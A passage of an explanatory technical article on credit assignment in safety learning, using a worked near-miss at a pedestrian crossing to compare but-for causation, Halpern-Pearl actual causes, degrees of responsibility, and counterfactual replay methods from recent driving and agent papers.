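# Credit assignment for safety learning from human demonstrations: finding the actions that caused a near-miss

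## Near-misses, demonstrations and the problem of blame

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action in a series contributed to the outcome. It arises whenever a machine learns from long stretches of behaviour with only occasional information about how they turned out. In safety learning, the behaviour often comes from people. Engineers record someone driving a car or steering a robot arm, then train a system on the recordings to do the same task without hurting anyone. Some recordings end in an accident or a near-miss, and whoever sorts them can usually see this quickly. It is much harder to identify which of several hundred actions was the cause, and a system that picks the wrong one may learn to avoid the action that prevented an accident.

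### States, actions and costs

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total. A state *s* is the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of the cars on a stretch of road. An action *a* is what the system does in that state, such as braking, steering or carrying on. A policy, written π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run of a policy. The reward, *r*(*s*, *a*), is the number received after each step, and it measures progress on the task.

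A demonstration is a recorded run from which a system learns, usually with a person at the controls. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, or training a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note the standard weakness of this approach, which is that a small prediction error takes the policy off the demonstrator's path and further errors cascade from there. A simpler problem for safety is that cloning treats every recorded action as worth copying, so the policy learns the mistake in a run that nearly ended in a collision along with everything else.

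One could subtract something from the reward for danger, but then a large enough gain elsewhere buys a dangerous action. The usual alternative keeps a second account. A cost, *c*(*s*, *a*), is a number that measures how unsafe an action is in a given state, and a constraint limits the total, whatever the reward for breaking it. Put the two accounts together and the result is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the system looks for the policy that solves

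$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big) \le \epsilon .$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over many runs, ε is the limit, and γ is a discount factor that makes later steps, including any late harm, count for less. If each collision has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and γ is 1, then a limit of 0.01 permits an average of one collision per hundred runs. Liu and colleagues call this a soft constraint, because a few runs may have very high costs as long as the average stays within the limit. When ε is zero, the constraint is hard and no run may incur any cost.

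The idea predates its use in machine learning. *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, a mathematical paper from 1991, looked for the policy with the highest long-run average reward among those whose average cost stays under a limit with probability one. Altman (1999) wrote a book on the subject, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, with a view to engineering trade-offs such as delay against throughput. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) base their whole account of safe reinforcement learning on the same formulation in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*.

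All of this assumes that *c* is given, but demonstrations usually come without it. The recording contains states and actions, perhaps with a note that the run was bad, and the learner has to work out which actions in which states deserve a high cost. Liu and colleagues also describe a version in which the cost is assigned to the whole trajectory and need not be a sum over steps. This version can express more, but it makes blame harder to assign, because when the cost is not a sum, no specific part of it belongs to any single action.

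### What counts as a near-miss

A near-miss is a run in which the safety margin *m*ₜ fell below a set threshold δ at some time *t* but no harm followed. Neither the choice of margin nor the choice of threshold is obvious.

In traffic research the standard margin is time-to-collision. It goes back to Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, who wanted an objective scale for traffic events and chose the time remaining until two vehicles collide as its unit. The calculation assumes that both keep their present speed and path. For one vehicle following another it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

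$$\text{TTC}(t) = \frac{d(t)}{v_{\text{follower}}(t) - v_{\text{leader}}(t)}$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a stationary lorry, has a time-to-collision of 2 seconds. If the gap is not closing, time-to-collision is undefined. *hia-gat* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts on freeways, also excludes pairs of vehicles that are closing at less than half a foot per second.

*A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic* (Antonsson, 2022) collects several known faults of minimum time-to-collision, including van der Horst's earlier observation that the value is low in severe conflicts but also in many mild ones. Antonsson is not a neutral judge, because his company, Streetscope, has patent applications on a rival measure, but readers can check this complaint with arithmetic. A car 1 m from a wall moving at 1 m/s and a car 30 m from the wall moving at 30 m/s are both one second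 from collision, but only the second collision is likely to kill anybody.

*Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) calls the choice of a threshold between safe and unsafe values a bottleneck for the whole field, though statistical methods for rare extremes have made the choice less arbitrary. *HERMES* (2026), another paper on predicting traffic conflicts, reports that the evidence increasingly favours using several measures together over a single threshold. One measure often used alongside others is post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Changing the margin or threshold changes which runs count as near-misses, so the choice affects what a learner works with before any question of blame comes up.

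### A useful and awkward signal

The attraction of near-misses is that there are more of them. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study fitted a hundred cars around Washington, D.C. with cameras, radar and motion sensors and recorded a year of everyday driving. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, analysed the 69 crashes for which the study had complete data, alongside 761 near-crashes, about eleven for each crash. (They define a near-crash by the rapid evasive manoeuvre that somebody had to make, where a definition by margin would look at how little room was left. The two mostly pick out the same events.)

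Near-crashes seem to carry information about crashes. Each additional near-crash in a driver's record was associated with a 23% higher frequency of crashes, and Guo and colleagues found no contributing factor in crashes that was missing from near-crashes. However, they could only compare how often various factors were present, not the causes directly. When they pooled crashes and near-crashes, the estimated danger of each risk factor they tested was lower than when they used crashes alone, so near-misses may indicate the right hazards but understate how dangerous they are.

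Drivers reacted in 95% of the near-crashes and 66% of the crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but only 5 of the 14 crashes. So a near-miss often involves much the same trouble as an accident, plus an action that prevents one.

Near-misses are difficult for a learning system to interpret. If it evaluates a run only by its outcome, every action in a near-miss looks acceptable because the run ended well. If it instead compares near-misses with ordinary driving, hard braking stands out because it is rare on a quiet trip and common in a near-miss. A naive system could then learn that braking hard is dangerous.

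### A pedestrian at a crossing

In an invented run, a driver accelerates from 14 to 20 m/s, then glances at a phone, which lengthens the driver's reaction time from 1 second to 1.5. A pedestrian steps out 56 m ahead. The car travels 20 × 1.5 = 30 m before the driver reacts. The driver then brakes at 8 m/s², and the car needs another 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. It stops after 55 m, 1 m short of the pedestrian.

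Treat the pedestrian as standing still in the car's path, and time-to-collision runs as follows.

| Moment | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Time-to-collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver accelerates, then glances at phone | no pedestrian in the road | 14, rising to 20 | none |
| Pedestrian steps out | 56 | 20 | 2.8 |
| Braking begins, 1.5 s later | 26 | 20 | 1.3 |
| After 1 s of braking | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
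| After 2 s of braking | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Car at rest, after 2.5 s of braking | 1 | 0 | none |

With a threshold of 1 second, this is a near-miss. The margin crosses the threshold about 0.6 seconds into the braking and reaches its lowest point half a second before the car stops. By then the driver has been doing the right thing for two seconds. While the driver was speeding up and looking at the phone, the measure was undefined because there was nothing in the road to collide with.

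The recording cannot show whether the acceleration, the glance, both, or the pedestrian caused the near-miss, because that depends on how the run would have gone if these had been different.

### When it went wrong, and what made it go wrong

Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, describes credit assignment in reinforcement learning as identifying which actions contributed most to an outcome, and traces the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961. Minsky was considering game-playing programs, and noted that a game of chess might involve a million decisions and end in a single win or loss. He asked whether each decision could receive a millionth of the credit, and answered that this works only in special cases where the decisions are independent enough of one another. Decisions in driving are not, because how much a late reaction matters depends on how fast the car is already going.

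When discussing near-misses, people use "blame" to mean both locating the moment a trajectory became unsafe and tracing back to the earlier action that led to that moment. In the crossing run, a time-to-collision alarm locates the unsafe moment reasonably well. It doesn't trace back to the action that led there, because both of the driver's earlier actions happened before the alarm had anything to measure.

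The 100-Car researchers used sensors to locate possible near-misses and people to identify what led to them. One trigger was braking of at least 0.5 g (half the acceleration of gravity) with a time-to-collision of 4 seconds or less, which the driver at the crossing would have set off. Each trigger saved the 60 seconds of video before it and the 30 seconds after. People then watched the clips from more than 110,000 triggers and found 10,548 genuine events. They coded the precipitating factor (the action that starts the chain of events), the evasive manoeuvre, and contributing factors, which could occur at any time. At the crossing, the pedestrian's step would probably be the precipitating factor and the braking the evasive manoeuvre. The phone would be a contributing factor, perhaps along with the speed. The scheme does not measure how much each factor mattered.

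A system can be built to do only the locating. *XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving agent, built on a language model, that keeps a memory of dangerous episodes. After a collision in simulation, the software steps backwards through the saved decisions and tries alternatives at each. It stops at the latest step where some action still leaves a way to avoid the crash in every traffic condition tested. It doesn't search earlier steps, on the grounds that their connection to the collision is weaker. For an episode without a collision, it picks the earliest step at which measured risk peaked. For a slow obstacle ahead, the risk score reaches its maximum once time-to-collision is 3 seconds or less. At the crossing, with the pedestrian in place of a stopped car, the software would therefore pick the moment the pedestrian stepped out. This rule is reasonable for an agent that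 needs advice on what to do in an emergency, but it doesn't help explain how the emergency came about.

### What a learner has to go on

How well a learner can do either job depends on what information comes with the recordings. The least informative is a trajectory-level label, which marks a whole run as safe or unsafe. At the crossing, the same label would apply to the acceleration, the glance, the braking and several minutes of blameless driving.

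A reviewer with more time can label segments of, say, ten seconds each. This narrows the search, but the result depends on where the segments are cut. If a cut falls between the glance and the pedestrian's step, the segment labelled unsafe contains the rescue but neither of the driver's earlier actions.

Sometimes the learner has only a small set of runs known to be bad and a large unlabelled set of good and bad ones. It then has to find what the bad runs share and the rest mostly lack, which brings back the problem of the hard braking. In other cases, the data contain only safe demonstrations by careful people. Liu and colleagues give the example of a grid where the demonstrator takes a detour even though a direct route is available, and the learner concludes that something about the direct route must be off limits. These demonstrations can show what careful people avoid, but they contain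 no accidents for the learner to explain.

The remaining kind comes from supervision, in which a person watches the system work and takes control when something looks wrong. The log records the moment of takeover. These records are easy to collect and give an exact time, but even a well-judged takeover is a reaction to a danger the supervisor has noticed, so it comes later than whatever caused the danger. Antonsson also objects that the decision to take over is subjective, and that safety drivers do it for many reasons, some unrelated to the system's decisions.

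## Replaying a run with one action changed

Counterfactual replay means removing or changing one action in a recorded trajectory and running it again to try to find out whether the near-miss would still have happened. Courts make the same comparison with the but-for test, which *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. An action is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it.

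### The crossing, replayed

The run at the pedestrian crossing is simple enough to replay with arithmetic. If *v* is the car's speed when the pedestrian steps out and *r* is the driver's reaction time, the distance left when the car stops is

$$m = 56 - \left(v\,r + \frac{v^2}{2\times 8}\right)$$

In the recorded run, *v* is 20 m/s and *r* is 1.5 seconds. Removing the acceleration sets *v* to 14 m/s, and removing the glance at the phone sets *r* to 1 second.

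| Replay | Speed (m/s) | Reaction time (s) | Stopping distance (m) | Distance left (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 20 | 1.5 | 55 | 1 |
| Without the glance | 20 | 1 | 45 | 11 |
| Without the acceleration | 14 | 1.5 | 33.25 | 22.75 |
| Without either | 14 | 1 | 26.25 | 29.75 |

In every row, the pedestrian steps out when the car is 56 m away. If the pedestrian stepped out at a fixed time instead, a car that had not accelerated would be further back at that moment, and a car that had accelerated harder might already have passed the crossing. Fixing the distance removes this effect of timing and keeps the effect of speed on stopping.

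For the same driving, the but-for causes depend on the threshold for a near-miss. If a near-miss is any run that leaves less than 5 m, the glance and the acceleration are both but-for causes, because removing either one leaves more than 5 m. With a threshold of 12 m, only the acceleration is a but-for cause, because removing the glance leaves 11 m, which is still a near-miss. With a threshold of 25 m, neither is a but-for cause, because removing either action alone still leaves a near-miss.

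Measuring the margin as time-to-collision gives the same pattern. The lowest time-to-collision is 0.5 seconds in the recorded run, about 1.7 without the glance, 2.5 without the acceleration and 3 without either. Thresholds of 1, 2 and 2.75 seconds therefore reproduce the three results.

### When either action would have been enough

The result at 25 m is hard to accept. The driver did two things that brought the car too close, but neither counts as a cause under the but-for test because the other alone would have been enough. The standard example in the literature is a forest fire started by both an arsonist's match and a lightning strike, either of which would have burned the forest down.

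Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a broader definition of an actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. The definition needs a causal model, meaning a list of variables and an equation for each that gives its value from the others. A set of actions *X* is then a cause of an outcome φ under three conditions:

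1. The actions and the outcome both really happened.
2. Some change to *X* would have prevented φ, possibly while holding certain other variables *W* at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller set of actions meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is

$$\varphi(u;\; X = x',\; W = w) = \text{false}$$

where the left-hand side is whether the outcome happens when the model's equations run from the background situation *u*, with the actions changed to *x*′ and *W* held at its actual value *w*. If *W* is empty and *X* is a single action, this is just the but-for test.

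Holding variables fixed is useful when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle's breaking doesn't depend on it whichever actual facts we hold fixed. Keeping the pedestrian at 56 m holds a fact fixed in the same way, if the model includes an equation for how the car's speed affects the car's position when the pedestrian steps out.

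At the crossing with a threshold of 25 m, changing only the acceleration or only the glance doesn't prevent the near-miss, but changing both does. So the pair is the cause, and each action is part of a cause. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each action is a cause by itself, because those versions also allow *W* to take values it never had. If the glance is already changed, changing the acceleration prevents the near-miss, and vice versa.

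Halpern sees merit in both answers. The older versions match how people talk about the forest fire, while the newer one distinguishes a fire that needed both match and lightning from a fire that needed only one. He also writes that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and that the most anyone can show is that a definition is useful.

### Degrees of responsibility

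A number for each action is usually useful to a learner. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an action's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. An action that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

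| Threshold | But-for causes | Responsibility of the acceleration | Responsibility of the glance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | both | 1 | 1 |
| 12 m | the acceleration | 1 | 0 |
| 25 m | neither alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |

As the threshold rises, the responsibility assigned to the glance falls from full to none, then rises to half. A learner trained with these numbers as targets would learn mostly about the threshold.

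One way round this is to drop the threshold and measure the lost margin in metres. The two actions together used up 28.75 m. Removing the glance alone restores 10 m and removing the acceleration alone restores 21.75 m, which adds up to 3 m too much, because the car travels 10 m during the half-second delay at the higher speed but only 7 m at the lower one. Some rule has to divide this overlap, and averaging over the two orders of removal assigns 8.5 m to the glance and 20.25 m to the acceleration. These figures at least don't change abruptly, though they still depend on the 56 m and on the assumed braking.

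Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame. They define blame as the responsibility an agent should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations the agent thought possible. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and one of them has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what someone should have believed than about what they did believe. A doctor who had never heard of a drug's side effects has no blame based on what he believed, but might have a great deal based on what he should have believed.

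For safety learning, blame in this sense may be the more useful quantity. Whether the glance mattered in this run depends on a pedestrian the driver could not have foreseen. A cost *c*(*s*, *a*) has to measure how dangerous it is to look at a phone at 20 m/s, averaged over the situations that might follow.

Computing any of this for a long recording takes a lot of time. A run of 300 actions contains 44,850 pairs, any of which might be a joint cause, and many more sets of three or more actions. Chockler and Halpern cite a proof that checking for an actual cause under the 2001 definition is NP-complete even when every variable is binary, so no known method is fast in every case. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) looks for causes with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples the possibilities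 and concentrates on promising branches, and then computes responsibility from the causes it finds.

### The brake, the omission and the pedestrian

The obvious wording of these definitions gives the wrong answer for the rescuing brake. If the driver had not braked, the run would have ended in a collision instead of a near-miss, so by the but-for test, the brake caused the near-miss.

Braking is counted as a cause of the near-miss because of how the outcome is worded. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) gives a contrastive version of the definition, in which one action *rather than* another caused one outcome *rather than* another. For example, braking rather than carrying on caused a near-miss rather than a collision, while accelerating rather than holding a steady speed caused a near-miss rather than an uneventful trip. To find dangerous actions, a learner needs the second contrast, which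 it can get by defining the outcome as "the margin fell below the threshold, with or without harm". Braking then no longer counts as a cause, since without it the margin would have been smaller still.

Omissions cause the opposite problem, because too many of them pass the but-for test. If the driver had slowed to 10 m/s before the crossing, 34.75 m would have been left even with the glance, more than if both of the driver's actual mistakes were removed. The driver's failures to take another road or stay at home also pass the test. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) gives a similar example, in which a fire depends on oxygen as much as on the match, but people call the match the cause and treat the oxygen as background.

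One remedy, developed by Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock, is to rank imagined situations by how normal they are and ignore any that are less normal than what actually happened. Watching the road is at least as normal as looking at a phone, so the glance stays on the list. The method presumably ignores staying at home. Whether it ignores slowing to 10 m/s for an empty crossing depends on what drivers normally do there, or on what they ought to do. The recording shows neither, so someone has to supply that standard.

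The pedestrian's step into the road is a but-for cause at every threshold, and above 29.75 m it is the only one of the three events that passes the test. An engineer training a driving system may reasonably leave it out of the candidates, because the system controls only the car. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou and Singla, 2022) treats the harder case in which several decision-makers contribute to the same outcome and each sees only part of the situation. It argues that an agent's responsibility should reflect how many of the causes it takes part in and how far it can manipulate its own responsibility score.

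The 1/(*k* + 1) rule shows why manipulation is a concern. With the 25 m threshold, if a driver accelerates but never looks at the phone, the acceleration is decisive and has responsibility 1. If the driver also looks at the phone, this second mistake lowers the responsibility of the acceleration to 1/2.

Another rule blames whatever the driver was doing at the last moment when the near-miss was still avoidable. XMind, the driving agent with a memory of dangerous episodes, uses a similar rule for collisions. At 20 m/s, the driver must start braking within 1.3 seconds of the pedestrian stepping out to leave 5 m. The driver started at 1.5 seconds, so the rule picks out a moment when the driver was still reacting. With a threshold of 12 m, the deadline is 0.95 seconds, which is too soon for even an attentive driver, so a human's last real chance to avoid the near-miss came before the pedestrian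 stepped into the road. The rule locates the last avoidable moment fairly precisely, but it doesn't identify what made that moment come so early.

### Deleting steps from a software agent's run

Replay is much easier when the run is a list of commands to a computer program. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, use it to train language-model agents on two simulated tasks, household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). An agent takes a series of steps and learns only at the end whether it succeeded. Wen and colleagues don't try to score each step. They sort the steps of a successful run into necessary and redundant ones, going through them from first to last:

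1. Skip the step and note which later actions the environment now rejects as impossible. These are its dependent steps.
2. Replay the run without the step, without its dependent steps, and without anything already labelled redundant.
3. If the task still succeeds, label the step and its dependent steps redundant and leave them out of all later replays.
4. If the task fails, label the step necessary.

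The procedure covers only steps that change something. It treats steps that only gather information, such as examining an object, as necessary by default, because a replay of fixed commands would turn out the same without them and so cannot show whether they were needed.

Leaving redundant steps out permanently helps the procedure find steps that are needed only because of an earlier redundant step. In an example from Wen and colleagues, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. The trip to the bathroom and the return are both unnecessary, but deleting only the return leaves the agent in the bathroom, and it fails. Once the procedure has removed the trip to the bathroom, it can recognise the return as redundant too.

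A small model learns from the labels to recognise redundant steps, and the agent receives less reward for runs that contain many of them. The system also cuts the redundant steps out of old runs and trains on the shortened versions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the agent succeeded on 92.2% of household tasks, against 86.7% for the best competing method, and on 71.9% of shopping tasks, against 67.2%. Successful household runs took 7.9 steps on average, down from 8.8. Removing the shortened and repaired runs from training hurt performance more than removing the step-by-step credit, so the success rates are only indirect evidence that the labels are right.

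The procedure is unreliable for assigning blame when two steps are substitutes, because its labels depend on the order in which it deletes them. Suppose an agent has to slice bread and picks up one knife at step 2 and another at step 5, either of which would work. The procedure deletes step 2, and the replay still succeeds with the second knife, so the procedure labels step 2 redundant. It then deletes step 5 as well, which leaves the agent without a knife, so it labels step 5 necessary. Working backwards through the same run would reverse the labels.

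This does no harm if the aim is a shorter run, since either knife will do, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to find out who or what was at fault. The same cumulative deletion can be applied to the crossing, with a threshold of 25 m, to find the actions that the near-miss needed. If the acceleration is deleted first, the near-miss remains, so the acceleration was not needed. When the glance is deleted as well, the near-miss disappears, so the glance gets all the blame, although the acceleration used up more than twice as much of the margin. If the glance is deleted first, the acceleration gets all the blame.

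When applied to the crossing, with success meaning that nobody is hurt, TrajEvolve's own test also fails to distinguish harmless redundant steps from nearly fatal ones. It correctly labels braking as necessary, but it labels accelerating as redundant, the same label it would give to changing the radio station. Wen and colleagues built the test to find wasted effort in successful runs. For failed runs, they have no replay labels and take the first error to be the first step that is either invalid or, according to the trained model, redundant.

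### Why a driving action needs a substitute

In a text environment, nothing changes between commands, so skipping a command leaves the state as it was. A car at 20 m/s keeps moving, so removing three seconds of acceleration from a recording means choosing what the car does instead, such as holding its speed, coasting or braking. Removing the three seconds as well would make the car's position jump forward.

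The result of a replay depends on which action replaces the original, so each replay needs to state its substitute. The table for the crossing assumed that the driver would have stayed at 14 m/s instead of accelerating to 20. If the driver had accelerated to 18 m/s instead, the car would have stopped after 47.25 m, with 8.75 m left. That is still a near-miss at the 12 m threshold, so accelerating to 20 rather than 18 did not cause the near-miss, although accelerating to 20 rather than staying at 14 did.

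The substitute action could be what this driver usually does, what a careful driver would do, what the law requires, or the smallest change that makes the run safe. The last option is attractive because it needs no theory of how people ought to drive.

### Looking for the smallest safe change

*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a driving model that uses a camera image, the car's state and its recent path to predict where the car should go over the next four seconds. It runs the model on training scenes in the NAVSIM simulator and collects the predictions that end in an at-fault collision or leave the drivable area.

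For each failure, the software reads a diagnosis directly from the simulator's record. For a collision, it notes the time of the first impact, what the car hit and where that object was. If the car left the road, the software notes when and on which side. Sun and colleagues prefer this to asking a large model for an explanation, which can get the time or cause wrong and is hard to check.

The correction comes from a bank of paths that human drivers took in the training data. The software groups the paths by shape, starts with the group closest to the failed path, and tries the paths in order of similarity. Similarity is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers that hold the forward position, sideways position and heading at each point, each scaled by how much it varies across the bank. Since a path that was safe in one place may not be safe in another, the simulator tests every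 candidate in the scene of the failure. The first to avoid a collision, stay on the road and keep an adequate time-to-collision becomes the correction. (It need not be the nearest safe path in the whole bank, because the search stops at the first group that contains one.)

The driving model is then trained to produce the diagnosis and the correction, given the failed path. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that is always higher for a safe path than for an unsafe one. In normal use, the model predicts a path without making a diagnosis. Scores are out of 100.

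| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on road | Time-to-collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Nearby corrections only | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| Human driver's own path as correction, then reinforcement learning | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
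| Nearby corrections, then reinforcement learning | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Most of the overall gain came from reinforcement learning. The corrections added half a point to the overall score but improved safety more, adding 1.8 points on time-to-collision and 0.9 on collisions, though they reduced progress somewhat. Small corrections also worked better than copying the human driver in the same scene, even though the human paths scored slightly higher on average (95.8 against 95.4). Leaving out the diagnosis lowered the overall score from 91.7 to 91.3. These differences are about a point, and Sun and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied across repeated training runs, so the ranking of the closest variants is uncertain.

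When used to assign blame, the method gives the time of the failure and a nearby path that would have avoided it. However, which paths count as nearby depends on the scale. At the crossing, with a threshold of 5 m, a driver who still glanced at the phone could have kept clear by driving about 1 m/s slower, reacting 0.2 seconds sooner, or braking at 9.5 m/s² instead of 8. These changes have different units, and dividing each by how much that quantity varies in a collection of human driving is only a convention. On some scales the smallest change would be to the braking, and the lesson would be that the driver should have braked harder.

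The four-second window also restricts which corrections the search can find. A prediction that begins when the pedestrian steps out starts at a fixed speed of 20 m/s. The search cannot change the earlier acceleration, so every correction is some form of braking or steering.

### How often attribution finds the annotated step

One can test an attribution method on many runs by counting how often it picks the step that people or models marked as responsible. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark of failures in teams of language-model agents, where the task is to name the agent at fault and the decisive step. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to things that agents did right. Its benchmark has 1,351 runs of software agents, each with one component, such as an instruction, a tool's output or an earlier decision,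 marked as the main cause of a particular action.

They tested two simple methods, neither of which involves asking a model to name the step. Both measure how probable the action is, according to a language model, given different parts of the record. The incremental method reveals the record one component at a time and picks the one that raises the probability most. The leave-one-out method deletes each component in turn and picks the one whose absence lowers the probability most. Pooling their results by how far the marked cause was from the action gives these rates of correct first choices:

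| Method | Cause immediately before the action (511 runs) | Cause further back (838 runs) | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 92% | 30% | 54% |
| Incremental | 45% | 32% | 37% |

Always choosing the component just before the action as the cause would be right in 511 of the 1,349 runs scored, or 38%. The incremental method does no better overall. Leave-one-out is very accurate when the cause is the component just before the action, though Chen and colleagues point out that 117 of those cases are nearly trivial. It is wrong about 70% of the time when the cause is further back.

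Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the intervening steps, which are plausible rival explanations. The deletion method is probably another reason. Leave-one-out removes a component from the record but, unlike a true replay, doesn't recompute the later steps, so it keeps even those that only happened because of that component. This is like deleting the acceleration from the crossing recording but leaving the speedometer at 20 m/s when the pedestrian appears. The acceleration seems to make no difference because its whole effect is still in the record.

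A language model helped write and check the annotations in the answer key, and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs have other reasonable explanations. The scores therefore measure agreement with an annotator's judgement about the cause, and no replay has confirmed that judgement.

### What a replay depends on

Recomputing the later steps requires a simulator, and driving simulators have to start from recordings that were rarely made for this purpose. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) began with a public set of more than 400,000 driving scenes. Their simulator could not handle traffic lights or overpasses, so they left out those scenes, which reduced the set to about 90,000. The data also didn't record the drivers' control inputs, so they inferred the actions from the vehicles' movements. A study that used such data to find which actions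 caused near-misses could not cover junctions with traffic lights, where there is presumably much to learn.

Small errors in the physics can change the result. Suppose the simulator assumes braking at 9 m/s² when the real car managed 8. Without the glance, the replayed car stops with 13.8 m left instead of the true 11 m, so at the 12 m threshold the glance is wrongly counted as a cause. This kind of error can be caught by replaying the unaltered run, which would end with 3.8 m left instead of the recorded 1 m.

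It is harder to check how other road users would have reacted. NAVSIM, the simulator behind RefineDrive, is non-reactive, according to its developers, so other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. A correction that looks safe in NAVSIM might have made the driver behind brake or a cyclist swerve. Using a learned driving model to control the other vehicles introduces different errors. When Jeon and colleagues randomly removed surrounding vehicles from scenes, which should have made driving easier, the driving models they tested did worse, apparently because the models relied on irrelevant vehicles as cues. A model that behaves oddly whenever a scene departs from its training data can't reliably predict what would have happened in an altered run.

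When no simulator is good enough, a learner can estimate an action's contribution from recorded runs alone. Hindsight credit assignment, which Schubert studied, does this using the probability of the action given what came later.

The result of a replay can depend heavily on how the pedestrian reacts to the car. The replays so far had the pedestrian stepping out when the car was 56 m away, whatever its speed. A real pedestrian might judge by time instead, and step out when the car seems to be 2.8 seconds away. In the recorded run, the car is moving at 20 m/s, so that distance is also 56 m. Without the acceleration, the car is moving at 14 m/s, so the pedestrian steps out at 39.2 m and the car stops with 5.95 m left, not 22.75 m. Without either action, it stops with 12.95 m left. At the 12 m threshold, where the acceleration had been the only cause, neither action is now a cause on its own.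 Replaying the original run cannot settle which assumption about the pedestrian is right, because both have the pedestrian stepping out at 56 m.

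## Why delayed consequences are hard to trace

Without a simulator good enough for replays, a learner has only the recordings and any labels that come with them. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) quotes half a dozen recent descriptions of credit assignment and finds that researchers agree informally on what credit is but say little about what it is mathematically. Most methods use an action's value, the total reward or cost likely to follow it, as a stand-in for credit.

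### One label and many suspects

If a reviewer labels a run of *T* steps unsafe, the label shows only that at least one step was at fault. Any combination of steps could be responsible, which leaves 2^*T* − 1 possibilities. That is 1,023 for ten steps and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

Even a learner that correctly assumes exactly one of the 300 steps caused the near-miss needs at least nine yes-or-no answers to be sure of finding it, and each run's label provides at most one. More runs help if they differ in informative ways. For example, a safe run that includes the same acceleration shows that the acceleration isn't always enough to cause a near-miss, although it might still be dangerous if the driver also glances at a phone.

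### Distant costs shrink

The discount factor γ multiplies a penalty that arrives *k* steps later by γ^*k*. If a recording has ten steps per second and γ is 0.99, a collision 20 seconds away counts for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, of its full penalty. If γ is 0.95, a collision only 10 seconds away counts for 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. An action that is certain to cause a collision in ten seconds then gets a smaller expected penalty than one with a 1% chance of causing a collision immediately.

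Setting γ to 1 removes this distortion, but then every later event in the run counts in full, including those unrelated to the action.

### Noisy totals and slow updates

The most direct way to estimate an action's cost is to average the total cost of the runs that contain it, which is called a Monte Carlo estimate. It is unbiased but noisy, because each total also includes chance variation from the rest of the run. Suppose 1% of runs without a glance at a phone end in a near-miss, compared with 2% of runs with one. The learner needs about 1,200 runs of each kind before that difference is twice its standard error.

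The main alternative is temporal-difference learning, which updates an estimate after every step. Let *V*(*s*) be the estimated future cost from state *s*. The learner moves it towards the cost it has just observed plus its own estimate for the next state:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\big(c_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big)$$

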